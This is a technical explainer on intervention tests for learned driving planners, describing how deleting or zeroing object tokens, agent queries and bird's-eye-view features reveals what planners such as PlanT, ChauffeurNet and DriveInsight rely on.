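# Interventions on object tokens and bird's-eye-view features in learned driving planners

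## Tokens, queries and bird's-eye-view features, and what it means to intervene on them

A learned driving planner is a neural network that takes in the traffic around the vehicle it controls, called the ego vehicle, and outputs the path and speed that vehicle should follow for the next few seconds. The plan is usually a series of waypoints, which are points on the ground at fixed time steps, measured in metres from the ego vehicle's current position. Some planners represent the traffic as a set of separate parts, for instance one vector of numbers per car. A researcher can then remove one car from the set, leave everything else unchanged, run the network again and measure how far the waypoints move.

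The experiment is useful because a planner can produce good plans while relying on the wrong information, and the usual way of training these networks makes that rather likely.

### Learning by imitation

In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert. *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) trained a planner of the same name on around 95 hours of driving in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The expert was a rule-based program with access to the other vehicles' true positions and actions. At each moment in the data, training compares the network's waypoints with the expert's and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Planners that work from camera images often learn instead from recordings of human driving, such as nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each.

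This procedure does not depend on why the expert braked. Suppose drivers in the recordings slow down at a certain corner because pedestrians cross there, and a building with a striking facade stands at the same corner. A network that brakes for the facade fits the recordings as well as one that brakes for the pedestrians. The facade is then a shortcut, meaning a cue that accompanies the right action in the training data but is not a reason for it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a building facade as one example in *CADET* and call the problem "causal confusion". They trace it to work by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, in which imitators relied on a brake-indicator light. The light is an effect of braking, so seeing it could make the learned driver worse.

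A planner's own speed can play the same role. In most recordings, a vehicle that is moving slowly will still be moving slowly half a second later, so a planner can reach a low training error by copying its current speed. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) tried giving the ego vehicle's speed to their successor to PlanT. Causal confusion hurt performance more than the extra information helped, so they left the speed out.

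### One parked van in three kinds of planner

For example, a van 5.5 m long and 2 m wide might be at the right-hand kerb, with its centre 9 m ahead of the ego vehicle and 2.1 m to the right.

In PlanT the van is an object token, a vector that stands for one object in the planner's input. The simulator supplies six numbers: the van's speed (zero), its forward and sideways position, its orientation, and the length and width of its box. PlanT uses a learned linear map to turn these into a longer vector, then adds a second learned vector that marks the object as a vehicle rather than part of the route. It passes all the tokens through a transformer, a network in which tokens exchange information by weighted sums, and produces four waypoints. PlanT is a privileged planner in this set-up because it receives true positions from the simulator instead of having to detect objects.

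A six-number token is the same for a van parked for the night and a van waiting in a queue if they stand in the same place, and it doesn't record hazard lights or an opening door. But the token is also easy to edit because it has so few numbers, each with a plain meaning. PlanT 2.0 adds classes for pedestrians, static objects, emergency vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights, but still describes each object by a box and a speed.

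On a real road, no simulator supplies the box. An end-to-end planner goes from sensor data to a plan in one trained network, often with detection and prediction stages inside it. In many of these planners, the van appears as a query, a learned vector that comes to represent one detected agent or one map element, such as a lane divider. *VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a group of agent queries that gather features of the scene, and a small decoder predicts location, class and orientation from each query. The number of queries does not match the number of objects, so a researcher has to use a confidence score to find the van's query. *Hint-AD* (2024), a work on making such planners interpretable, keeps only the VAD queries with a classification score above 0.5.

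*SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) represents each agent in two parts. One is a box of eleven numbers: three for position, three for size, two for heading and three for velocity. The other is a learned feature vector, which the network fills by sampling the camera images around that box. The numbers in the box have known meanings. The feature vector comes from pixels, so it may well encode the hazard lights and the open door, but its entries have no labels. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) builds a new planner on SparseDrive's encoder and keeps the pairing of feature vector and box.

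*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, a planner with a different kind of representation near its input. Its bird's-eye-view (BEV) features form a grid over the ground around the ego vehicle, with one feature vector per cell. *Hint-AD* writes the grid as an array of height × width × channels and notes that VAD has the same encoder. If each cell were half a metre across, the van's box would cover 11 × 4 = 44 cells. Those cells aren't labelled as the van's, and they also hold whatever the network has stored about the asphalt and the kerb. Training may also have spread information about the van into neighbouring cells. A researcher who wants to delete the van from the grid must therefore choose a region to blank, which will leave part of the van behind if it is too small and remove the kerb as well if it is too large. UniAD and VAD also have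 queries on top of the grid, so the same van can be represented in both the grid and the queries.

### Intervening, as opposed to looking

Comparing a few thousand plans with and without a parked van nearby cannot show whether a planner slows down because of the van. The plans with a van are probably slower, but vans park in narrow, busy streets, where plans are slower anyway, so the correlation cannot separate the effect of the van from the effect of the street.

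In a transformer, an attention weight gives only a token's share in a weighted sum at one layer. Renz and colleagues rank vehicles for PlanT by the attention weights of their tokens, but a token with a large weight may still contribute little, and later layers may cancel its contribution. In some planners the weights are not available. SparseDrive's optimised attention code never exposes them, which is one reason Guo and colleagues measure the effect of deletions instead.

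To intervene, a researcher sets the van's token to a chosen value, holds all other inputs fixed and runs the network again. If the random seed and any stored memory are also held fixed, any difference between the two plans must come from the edit. Guo and colleagues use the notation of causal inference, in which P(Y | S) is the distribution of plans Y when the scene description happens to be S, and P(Y | do(S)) is the distribution when someone sets it to S.

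The effect being measured depends on how much of the system is rerun. Editing the representation while keeping the perception outputs fixed gives the planner-only effect. Removing the van from the scene or the image and rerunning the system from the cameras onward gives the total effect, which includes how the detector responds to the altered image.

### The plan change, and the ways to delete a token

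Guo and colleagues write the planner as a function f(Q, e). Here Q = {q_1, …, q_N} is the set of tokens or queries and e is the state of the ego vehicle. The output is a list of waypoints with two coordinates each. Let m_i be the operation that deletes token i. The plan change for that token is

r_i = ‖ f(Q, e) − f(m_i(Q), e) ‖

The double bars denote Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two plans' coordinates. Renz and colleagues instead sum absolute differences when they delete objects from the input of PlanCNN, an image-based baseline, and Guo and colleagues report a relative change for SparseDrive. Values of r_i from different papers are therefore not on the same scale.

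The ego vehicle's vector e can also carry information about the surrounding scene, not only speed and steering angle. SparseDrive initializes e with an average over a coarse feature map from the front camera. Sun and colleagues chose this so that obstacles the detector misses can still influence the plan. Deleting the van's query from Q may therefore leave a trace of the van in e.

Deletion is the most common edit, and m can delete a whole group of tokens at once. With object tokens, a researcher can also move the van by changing two numbers, change its class or speed, or insert a vehicle that was never there. Gerstenecker and colleagues chose an object-based planner for this reason, because controlled changes to camera images or laser scans take far more work. Moving a detected query is less clean, because rewriting the position in a SparseDrive box doesn't change the feature vector beside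 it, which came from pixels at the old position. For BEV features, the natural edit is to blank a region.

Something has to take the place of a deleted token, unless the network accepts a list of any length. PlanT does, so its van can simply drop out. Otherwise the options are roughly these:

- **Zeros.** This is the easiest filler, but zero is a value like any other. Six zeros in PlanT's raw input would describe a stationary vehicle of no size at the ego vehicle's own position.
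- **The average vector** over many tokens. It keeps the numbers in a familiar range, though an average vehicle is still not the absence of a vehicle.
- **A learned null token**, a vector that training has tied to "nothing here". A planner has one only if somebody trained it that way.

Guo and colleagues define deletion as replacing a token with an average query or a null token, but they use zeros for SparseDrive. They also propose a variant that replaces the token with several typical vectors in turn and averages the resulting plans. Any of these replacements may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in training, in which case the network's response may mean little.

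### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The ego vehicle drives at about 6 m/s behind a lead vehicle that is coming to a stop, with the parked van on the right. The planner outputs six waypoints, half a second apart, each written as a pair of distances in metres, forward and to the left.

| Time | All vehicles present | Lead vehicle deleted | Parked van deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
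| 0.5 s | (2.9, 0.1) | (3.0, 0.1) | (2.9, 0.0) |
| 1.0 s | (5.5, 0.2) | (6.0, 0.2) | (5.5, 0.0) |
| 1.5 s | (7.7, 0.3) | (9.0, 0.3) | (7.7, 0.0) |
| 2.0 s | (9.5, 0.3) | (12.0, 0.3) | (9.5, 0.0) |
| 2.5 s | (10.9, 0.2) | (15.0, 0.2) | (10.9, 0.0) |
| 3.0 s | (11.9, 0.1) | (18.0, 0.1) | (11.9, 0.0) |

Without the lead vehicle, the plan no longer brakes. The forward differences from the original plan are 0.1, 0.5, 1.3, 2.5, 4.1 and 6.1 m. Their squares add up to 62.22, so r = √62.22 = 7.9 m. The size of the original plan, computed the same way, is 21.2 m, so the relative change is 7.9/21.2 = 0.37.

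For the van, the differences are all sideways: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 m. Their squares sum to 0.28, so r is 0.53 m, or 0.025 in relative terms. By this measure the lead vehicle matters fifteen times as much as the van. Yet if the ego vehicle is 1.9 m wide, the straight path passes the van with a gap of 15 cm, and the detour widens the gap to 45 cm. Changes of speed dominate the distance between plans because the resulting differences in position grow towards the last waypoints, while a swerve that prevents a scrape adds little. Ranking objects by r_i therefore partly ranks them by how much they affect speed.

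### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

The plan change measures the difference between two plans by the same network. Researchers measure how good each plan is separately, in two ways.

Open-loop testing gives the planner a recorded moment and measures the average distance between its waypoints and the path the recorded driver took (the L2 error), usually along with the share of plans that would have hit something. The plans never move the vehicle, so small mistakes cannot grow into large ones. Knowing the vehicle's own motion also lowers the L2 error. Jiang and colleagues report an average error of 0.72 m for the larger version of VAD and 0.37 m for the same model with the ego vehicle's status as an added input, even though that input gives no better information about the traffic. Guo and colleagues cite a stronger result by Li and colleagues, in which open-loop scores stayed almost the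 same after the perception input was removed.

In closed-loop testing, the plans drive the vehicle. A controller turns the waypoints into steering and braking, the simulator advances the scene, and the planner plans again from the resulting situation. CARLA's main metric for this is the driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by an infraction score that starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor with each collision or other infraction. Renz and colleagues call the driving score a weighted average, while Gerstenecker and colleagues give the product. The product fits PlanT's own figures, since a route completion of 93.55% times an infraction score of 0.87 is 81.4, close to the reported driving score of 81.36.

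On long routes, the multiplication can give a planner a lower score for driving further. Suppose a planner commits one infraction in every tenth of the route, and each infraction multiplies its score by 0.7. After three tenths of the route, its score is 30 × 0.7³, or about 10. If it finishes, its score is 100 × 0.7¹⁰, which is less than 3. For this reason, Gerstenecker and colleagues switch to a normalised driving score on the official CARLA validation routes, which average 12.4 km.

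Driving scores are also used to compare planners trained with different inputs, which is easy to confuse with an intervention. Renz and colleagues trained a version of PlanT without the speeds of other vehicles, and its driving score was 72.34, compared with 81.36 for the full version. Including speed evidently helps, but because the scores come from two different networks, they don't show how much the full PlanT's plan depends on the speed of any particular car. Measuring that requires editing the car's speed in the input to the trained network.

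Most studies intervene on a single frame and compute r_i only for that moment, so a large plan change may correspond to a crash or to a wobble that the next plan would have corrected.

### What a large plan change shows

A large r_i shows that the plan depends on the token, given the rest of the scene and the filler in use. r_i has no sign, so a deletion that makes the plan six metres longer can give the same value as one that makes it six metres shorter. A small r_i does not reliably show that the plan ignores the token. If two cars stand abreast across the road, deleting either one leaves a good reason to stop, so both get an r_i near zero even though the planner may be braking for both. Only deleting the pair would reveal this dependence. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method, which examines queries one at a time and can miss a shortcut spread thinly over many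 of them.

r_i measures how much the network's plan depends on a token, but judging whether that dependence is right requires knowing about the road. If the facade at the corner had been a token with a plan change of 7.9 m, the formula would have treated it the same as the lead vehicle. Guo and colleagues consider reliance on a query justified if the object it represents can physically affect what the ego vehicle should do, as a crossing pedestrian can, and spurious if the plan change is large but the object can't have such an effect.

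They also argue that more data of the same kind would not settle it. A shortcut can be detected if it varies with conditions, as when a planner brakes for a billboard in sunshine but not in rain. But if the facade coincides with braking in sun, rain and darkness, its r_i is large and steady, and so is the pedestrian's. The standard for what ought to matter then has to come from outside the planner's behaviour. Guo and colleagues use the geometry of the scene: where an object is, how fast it is closing in, and whether it is in the way.

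## Early deletion tests: ChauffeurNet, CausalAgents and PlanT

Guo and colleagues used the geometry of the scene to decide what should matter to a planner. Three earlier tests used other standards: traffic rules in ChauffeurNet (2018), human labellers' judgments in CausalAgents (2022), and a hand-written driving program in PlanT (2022). Only the ChauffeurNet test removed objects from a planner's input and then let that same planner drive.

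### ChauffeurNet: driving without the stop sign

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from the self-driving car company Waymo, presents a planner trained on about 60 days of expert driving. A separate perception system detects the road users, and the planner receives the result as a stack of top-down images, each 400 by 400 pixels at 20 cm per pixel. One image shows the road map, including lanes, kerbs, crosswalks and stop signs. Others show the traffic lights, the speed limits, the intended route and the ego vehicle's own box. A sequence covering the past second shows vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as plain boxes, and a last image shows the ego vehicle's positions over the past eight seconds as a trail of points. The network outputs ten future positions, 0.2 s apart.

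A network can use the trail of points as a shortcut, just as it can use the ego vehicle's own speed. An expert slows down well before a stop sign, so the network could learn to stop only when the trail already shows it slowing down. In closed-loop driving, the trail comes from the network's own past plans, so the vehicle never starts to slow down and runs the sign. Bansal and colleagues therefore erased the trail, apart from the current position, in half of the training examples.

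ChauffeurNet used an input ablation to test whether the trained planner stops for the right reasons. It ran 20 simulated scenarios with and without the stop signs drawn on the road map, and another 20 with and without the other vehicles, keeping everything else constant. The project page captions the second pair of clips "With Perception Boxes Rendered" and "No Perception Boxes Rendered", which suggests that the test emptied the whole layer of road users instead of removing individual cars.

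Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) reports that the vehicle came to a full stop when the stop sign was on the map, but no longer did so without it. The vehicle also stopped behind other vehicles and moved off when they did, and it continued along its route once their boxes were removed. Bansal and colleagues report correct behaviour in all the scenarios and conclude that the planner responds to the correct features.

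The edit comes after perception, so the effect is in the planner alone. It is also a fairly clean effect. Blank road is ordinary in these images, so the filler problem hardly arises. Deleting the sign also leaves the shape of the junction on the map, and the vehicle then drove through, so the junction alone can't have made it stop.

The evidence is limited in other ways. Even if the 20 scenarios were independent, 20 correct results are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate of up to 14%. Bansal and colleagues report only that the behaviour was correct and give no distances between plans. They ran the ablation only on the final planner, so we can't tell whether its extra training produced the right dependence or plain imitation would have passed too. (All their versions, including the plainest, stopped for stop signs in a separate set of 20 scenarios.) Deleting every vehicle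 at once also can't distinguish a planner that stops for the car ahead from one that stops whenever many boxes are present.

A planner that responds to other vehicles can still hit them. In 20 scenarios with a car parked on the right shoulder, the final version of ChauffeurNet collided in 10%, and the earlier versions in about half. Bansal and colleagues note that in some of these scenarios the planner's vehicle starts out moving too fast to avoid the parked car.

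Removing a stop sign shows that the planner uses stop signs, but the ChauffeurNet tests did not delete anything irrelevant. To find a shortcut by deletion, someone first has to decide which things should not affect the plan.

### CausalAgents: deleting what people call irrelevant

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues at Google and Waymo (2022) had people make that decision. They asked human labelers which road users had influenced the recording vehicle in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic.

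The models they tested forecast motion. They do not plan, and nothing drives on their output. In this dataset, as *Curb Your Attention* (2024), a later forecasting work that reuses the benchmark, describes the task, a model receives 1.1 seconds of traffic and forecasts the following 8 seconds. Roelofs and colleagues scored only the forecasts for the recording vehicle, which are the nearest thing to a plan. Each model gives six candidate paths, and the error, called minADE, counts only the best one:

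minADE = min over k of (1/T) Σ_t ‖ ŷ_t^k − y_t ‖

Here ŷ^k is the k-th candidate, y is the vehicle's actual path, and t runs over the T time steps. Roelofs and colleagues average this error over horizons of 3, 5 and 8 seconds.

Five people labelled each 20-second segment in a three-dimensional viewer with camera images. The instructions told them to mark any car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence "would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way", and to mark it when in doubt. An agent counted as causal if at least one of the five marked it, and 24% of the causal agents had only one vote. The criteria were deliberately generous because deleting an agent wrongly labelled irrelevant changes the right answer, and the benchmark then counts the model's correct response to the deletion as an error. Even so, only 13% of agents on average were labelled causal. They were 28.4 m from the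 vehicle on average, against 49.4 m for all agents, and cyclists were more likely to be causal than cars or pedestrians.

Roelofs and colleagues deleted an agent by setting its validity flag to false at every time step. They first checked that each model ignores data marked invalid, so this test needs no filler either. They made four versions of each scene: one without any non-causal agents, one without a random subset of the non-causal agents equal in number to the causal agents, one without any stationary agents, and one without the causal agents.

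The table gives results for the three models trained to forecast only the recording vehicle. MultiPath++ is a recurrent network, and the other two are transformers. The last four columns show the average absolute change in error per scene, in metres.

| Model | Error, full scene | Error, all non-causal deleted | Change: all non-causal | Change: equal number of non-causal | Change: stationary | Change: causal |
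|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.153 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 0.042 | 0.054 | 0.122 |

Deleting all non-causal agents changed the error, in either direction, by an average of 37.5% of its original value for MultiPath++, 26.8% for SceneTransformer and 25.7% for Wayformer. For three further versions trained to forecast every agent in the scene, the change was between 25.1% and 34.5%. Roelofs and colleagues summarise this as a 25–38% change. That figure counts both increases and decreases in error, so it is larger than the rise in average error, which was only 2 to 8% across the six models. For example, if one scene's error goes from 0.40 to 0.60 m and another's from 0.40 to 0.20 m, the average error stays the same while the average absolute change is 0.20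 m.

Deleting agents often raised the error, but it also often lowered it. For MultiPath++, deleting the non-causal agents lowered the error in 43.0% of scenes, and deleting the causal agents lowered it in 42.7%. The error changed by 0.1 m or less in most scenes, but a long tail of scenes changed by more than a metre, and a few by as much as 8 m. In one of the bad cases, after the non-causal agents were deleted, some of the forecasts showed a right turn in the middle of a straight road.

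The absolute change in error compares each forecast with the recorded path, not with the other forecast, so it also differs from the plan change r_i from the first section. A forecast that shifts from one metre left of the recorded path to one metre right of it has moved two metres with no change in error. The figures therefore understate how far the forecasts moved. Roelofs and colleagues also compared the two sets of paths directly, measuring their overlap on a half-metre grid, and found the same ordering. Removing a few non-causal agents had small effects, while removing all of them or removing the causal agents had much larger ones.

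The models give more weight to causal agents than to non-causal ones, but they don't ignore the non-causal ones. Deleting causal agents changes the error two and a half to three times as much as deleting the same number of non-causal agents. The changes in the table are nearly equal (for SceneTransformer, 0.067 m without the non-causal agents and 0.068 m without the causal ones) because the non-causal deletion removes around 87% of the agents and the causal deletion around 13%.

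Why they don't is less clear. Roelofs and colleagues offer several explanations, with some evidence for each:

- **Overfitting.** A model that they trained far past its best point became more sensitive to the deletions. More data helped: with 10% of the training set the relative change was 37.0%, and with all of it 25.1%.
- **Stand-ins for the map.** Some forecasts break the rules of the road once the agents have gone, as if the model had been reading the drivable area off the traffic, although it also gets a detailed map.
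- **Unfamiliar scenes.** A busy junction with seven-eighths of its traffic missing may be unlike anything in training, and sensitivity does grow with the share of agents removed.
- **Missed manoeuvres.** The six candidates may all follow one manoeuvre at different speeds. Deleting agents can then switch the forecast to another manoeuvre and leave the real one uncovered.

The third explanation is again that the test scenes are off-distribution. This is a problem for the benchmark, because a model could fail on empty junctions without having learned any shortcut. One way to check is to train on scenes with some agents missing. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly dropped each stationary agent with probability 0.1 during training, the average change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 m. This modest gain doesn't settle the question, because the training scenes were still nearly full and the test scenes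 nearly empty.

The last explanation doesn't apply well to planners, because ChauffeurNet and PlanT both receive the route and don't need to guess whether the vehicle will turn right. Still, imitation planners learn from much the same objective as forecasters, so they likely have similar dependences, though CausalAgents didn't test any imitation planners.

### Are the labels right?

Roelofs and colleagues describe a weakness in the labels. If the vehicle follows a queue of five cars, the labellers should mark only the car directly in front as causal, even though braking by the first car will eventually affect the vehicle. The benchmark treats the other four as non-causal and deletes them. A forecaster that had learned to account for several cars ahead, as good drivers do, would change its forecast after the deletion and score worse.

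Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*. They also object that labellers judge agents one at a time, while the benchmark removes them in groups. The example of two cars abreast in the first section shows why that could matter. Roelofs and colleagues had themselves raised this problem with earlier work that ranked agents by single deletions. Their instructions should catch such a pair, because labellers are told to mark every agent with any influence, but labellers could still miss weaker effects that only add up in a group.

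Real traffic can't be replayed with a car missing. Rahimi and colleagues therefore used ORCA, a simulator in which agents steer around one another, and compared the ego agent's true path before and after each removal. The ego agent often changed its behaviour when more than two non-causal neighbours were removed together. In those cases the recorded path is no longer the right answer, so the benchmark's error means little. The simulated scenes have 8 to 18 agents, including the ego agent, walking through an open area, so the results don't show how often this happens on a road. On the simulated data, most recent forecasters were already fairly stable when non-causal agents were removed, but had more trouble with indirect effects.

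In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) later measured the effect of single agents using Shapley values, which divide credit among the members of a group. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the result when it joins the scene, over all possible joining orders. For the two cars abreast, whichever joins first causes the stop and the second adds nothing, so each gets a value of one half. Deleting one car at a time from the full scene gives both a value of zero. Exact Shapley values need up to 2^n runs for n agents, so Jost and colleagues approximate them from random orders.

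They applied this to forecasting error and found that a small group of agents improves the forecasts while a larger group makes them worse. The two effects nearly cancel, so the forecasters were only slightly more accurate with surrounding agents than without them. That would explain why forecasts improved after a deletion in so many CausalAgents scenes. The harmful agents also increased error much more on new scenes than on training scenes, which is consistent with overfitting. The agents that helped varied considerably between training runs of the same architecture, so a list of relevant agents for one trained network may not apply to another.

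### PlanT: tokens, route and attention

PlanT is a planner, and Renz and colleagues proposed their test to find out whether a planner picks out the vehicle that matters. Its vehicle tokens cover vehicles within 30 m. The route uses the same six-number format. CARLA supplies a dense line of points along the route, an algorithm thins them out, and each stretch between two remaining points becomes a rectangle as wide as the lane and at most 10 m long. A route token contains the segment's place in the sequence, starting from 0 for the nearest, instead of a speed. PlanT receives two segments, so its input describes at most 20 m of road, without lane markings or kerbs.

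In *Supplementary Material for PlanT*, Renz, Chitta and colleagues report that a small version of PlanT had a driving score of 72.01 with the 10 m limit and 62.78 without it. They attribute the difference to long straight roads, which without the limit would produce boxes of lengths that never appeared in training. If so, one unfamiliar value in a token is enough to worsen the planner's driving, which is a risk when editing tokens by hand.

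Besides these tokens, the transformer receives a learned vector called the CLS token, which belongs to no object. At each layer it gathers information from the other tokens, and only its final state goes to the decoder, a small recurrent network that produces the four waypoints. The traffic light state bypasses the transformer and reaches the decoder as a single red-or-green bit, so deleting tokens cannot remove a red light. During training, each vehicle's final vector is also trained to predict that vehicle's state at the next time step. On the smallest dataset, this extra task raised the driving score by more than 30 points.

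Since everything the waypoints contain about other vehicles passes through the CLS token, its attention weights are an obvious place to look for what matters. The relevance score of vehicle i is the sum of the weights that the CLS token gives it:

s_i = Σ_l Σ_h a_i^(l,h)

Here l runs over the layers and h over the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step within a layer. The largest PlanT has eight layers with eight heads each, so s_i is the sum of 64 weights. The scores require no extra computation, because a single run of the planner already produces them.

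### The relative filtered driving score

To check such a ranking, Renz and colleagues hand it to another driver. That driver is the rule-based expert that produced PlanT's training data. It predicts where all the vehicles will be, brakes if one of them will cross its path, and can identify that vehicle as its reason for braking. The protocol runs as follows:

1. At a given moment in the simulation, the planner under test runs once. Its waypoints go unused.
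2. Every vehicle gets a relevance score from that run.
3. A filter removes all vehicles except the top-ranked one from the expert's input.
4. The expert drives, checking for collisions with that one vehicle only.
5. At the end, the expert's driving score is divided by the score it gets when it checks against all vehicles.

The result is the relative filtered driving score, in percent. It should be about 100 if the ranking always puts the vehicle the expert brakes for first, because the filter then does not harm the expert's driving. If the ranking misses that vehicle, the filter removes it from the expert's input and the expert drives into it.

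Renz and colleagues compared three vehicle rankings. The simplest, which puts the closest vehicle first, scored 29.13 ± 0.54. The second came from PlanCNN, their image-based planner, which receives the same vehicles, speeds and route as PlanT, drawn as a three-layer image. They erased one vehicle at a time from the image and ranked the vehicles by how far the waypoints moved. This ranking scored 82.83 ± 6.79. PlanT's attention ranking scored 96.82 ± 2.12. The unfiltered expert has a driving score of 76.91 in their main results, so these percentages correspond to driving scores of very roughly 22, 64 and 74.

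In one of the paper's examples, PlanT gave the top score during a merge to a vehicle approaching from behind in the other lane. In another, two nearer vehicles were pulling away at speed, and PlanT gave the top score to a slower vehicle beyond them, which the ego vehicle would have hit without braking. The attention ranking sometimes wrongly put a vehicle close behind the ego vehicle first.

All of this filters the expert's input. PlanT's own input stays complete, and nobody measures its waypoints. The score of 96.82 therefore shows that PlanT's ranking is useful to another driver, but not that PlanT's own plan depends on the top-ranked vehicle. PlanT could give the right car the highest attention weights but brake for some other reason, and the score would be the same. Jost and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues in which attention weights often didn't match other measures of importance.

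The two are probably related. PlanT learned to copy this expert, and to copy its braking, it needs information about the vehicle the expert braked for. We would therefore expect a high score if the plan uses that vehicle. This explanation is only plausible, but it would be simple to test by deletion because PlanT accepts a list of any length. One would drop the top-ranked token, run the planner again and measure r_i. At about 11 ms a run, testing every vehicle in a twenty-vehicle scene would take about a fifth of a second. Renz and colleagues ran a deletion test only on PlanCNN.

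That also makes the two planners harder to compare. The 14-point gap could come from PlanT's different architecture or from the different method Renz and colleagues used to obtain its ranking. Driving skill probably isn't the reason, because over three training runs each, PlanT averaged a driving score of 77.90 and PlanCNN 74.94, with a spread of about 3 points between runs. Deletion may also have underrated vehicles that were each reason enough to brake. A deletion ranking for PlanT would have shown whether the gap came from the architecture or the ranking method.

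The closest-vehicle baseline is also easy to beat, because the closest vehicle is often one in the next lane or behind that the expert has no reason to brake for. A fairer baseline would rank vehicles by whether their current speed and heading take them across the ego vehicle's path. Renz and colleagues use this check in one of their baseline planners, but they don't report a ranking based on it.

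The score also can't detect shortcuts. Suppose PlanT attends to an irrelevant parked car on an empty street. The filter passes the car to the expert, which finds no collision ahead and drives on, so the score is unaffected. The score falls only when the filter leaves out a vehicle the expert needs. It therefore depends on the expert's driving, which has faults. The expert sometimes enters a junction, predicts a collision and stops there, blocking other traffic. PlanT tends to wait further back in those situations, so a ranking that suits the expert is little evidence of why PlanT waited.

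The 2022 experiments thus did not test PlanT's own reliance on its tokens. Three years later, Gerstenecker and colleagues tested such reliance in PlanT 2.0 by editing the planner's input directly.

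## DriveInsight: blanking bird's-eye-view features and scene tokens

In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) at Baidu tested DriveInsight, a planner that receives the surrounding traffic twice, as BEV features computed from its sensors and as tokens from the simulator. They set its inputs to zero one at a time and let it drive in CARLA. It drove almost as well without the obstacle tokens, and they concluded that those tokens are insignificant for the plan. That conclusion is too strong, because the BEV features may well contain information about the same obstacles.

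### Two descriptions of the same scene

DriveInsight builds its BEV grid from four cameras and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. For each camera pixel, a network estimates how likely each possible depth is. The planner spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight in those proportions, then collects the features that land in the same ground cell. A separate network turns the lidar points into a second grid, which covers 8 m behind the ego vehicle, 30.4 m ahead and 19.2 m to either side. Convolutions, which compute each cell's new features from the cell and its neighbours, merge the two grids. The planner also stores grids from recent frames, shifts them to match the ego vehicle's current position and merges them with the current grid.

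The tokens describe three kinds of things:

- **The ego vehicle:** its current speed and its past speeds.
- **The surroundings:** the map, obstacles, traffic lights and stop signs.
- **Navigation:** a command such as "left" or "straight", a target point, and the route. Target points can be hundreds of metres apart, while the route has a point every metre.

An end-to-end planner would normally have to predict its surroundings. Li and colleagues took the surroundings from the simulator to keep the analysis simple, so DriveInsight is a privileged planner with respect to its tokens. The network uses attention to gather information from the tokens and the grid into an ego query, a vector that represents the vehicle's own plan, and then converts that vector into waypoints.

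### The zeroing table

The table gives the results, ordered by driving score.

| Input set to zero | Driving score | Change | Route completion (%) | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 95.30 | | 99.26 | 0.96 |
| Route | 20.64 | −74.66 | 29.03 | 0.64 |
| Target point | 32.64 | −62.66 | 47.47 | 0.69 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 | −45.56 | 81.60 | 0.68 |
| BEV features | 51.66 | −43.64 | 80.82 | 0.66 |
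| Current speed | 88.61 | −6.69 | 93.36 | 0.93 |
| Past speeds | 93.92 | −1.38 | 99.59 | 0.94 |
| Map | 94.55 | −0.75 | 99.78 | 0.94 |
| Obstacles | 94.86 | −0.44 | 98.43 | 0.95 |
| Stop signs | 94.91 | −0.39 | 99.25 | 0.95 |
| Command | 96.61 | +1.31 | 99.11 | 0.97 |

Four inputs clearly matter. Without the route or the target point, the vehicle mostly fails to reach the end. Without the BEV features or the traffic lights, it still covers about four-fifths of the distance but commits many more infractions. *Perception in Plan* (2025) also found BEV features important. Its planner attends to image, BEV and agent features, and it lost the most performance when it could no longer attend to the BEV features.

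The differences in the bottom five rows are too small to interpret. The baseline matches DriveInsight's results on Town05 Short, a benchmark of 32 routes of 70 m each, so each row probably comes from about 2.2 km of driving. If a collision multiplies a route's score by 0.6, one extra collision on one route lowers the average by 40/32 = 1.25 points. The obstacle, map and stop-sign rows all differ from the baseline by less than that. Zeroing the command raised the score by 1.31 points, which could be a real improvement or one fewer infraction by chance. Li and colleagues report no repeat runs, so we can't tell which.

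A later test on PlanT 2.0 handled noise more carefully than DriveInsight, whose table has no noise threshold. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, found that merely reordering the objects in PlanT 2.0's input changes its plan a little. They measured these changes and set thresholds at the 99th percentile, 2.0 m/s for the planned speed and an average of 1.5 m for the path. They count an object as relevant only if removing it changes the speed or path by more than its threshold.

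Short routes also give obstacles few chances to affect the driving. DriveInsight completed all ten routes of the Town05 Long benchmark, each about 1 km, but its driving score was only 66.6, so it evidently committed infractions. Zeroing the obstacle tokens on those routes would have been a harder test.

### Did each row use the same trained network?

The table could come from one trained planner with different inputs set to zero at test time, which would be an intervention. It could also come from eleven planners, ten of them each trained without one of the inputs. That would compare separate networks rather than intervene on one, as Renz and colleagues did when they trained PlanT without other vehicles' speeds.

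The paper doesn't say whether it zeroed components in one trained network or trained separate networks without them. It calls the table an ablation study, which can mean either. Its description of setting components to zero fits a single network better, and so does the target-point row. Li and colleagues describe the route as an interpolated version of the target points, so a planner that has the route should hardly need the target point. A network trained without target points would presumably learn to follow the route, yet the score fell to 32.64. That looks more like the result of removing the target point from a network that had learned to use it.

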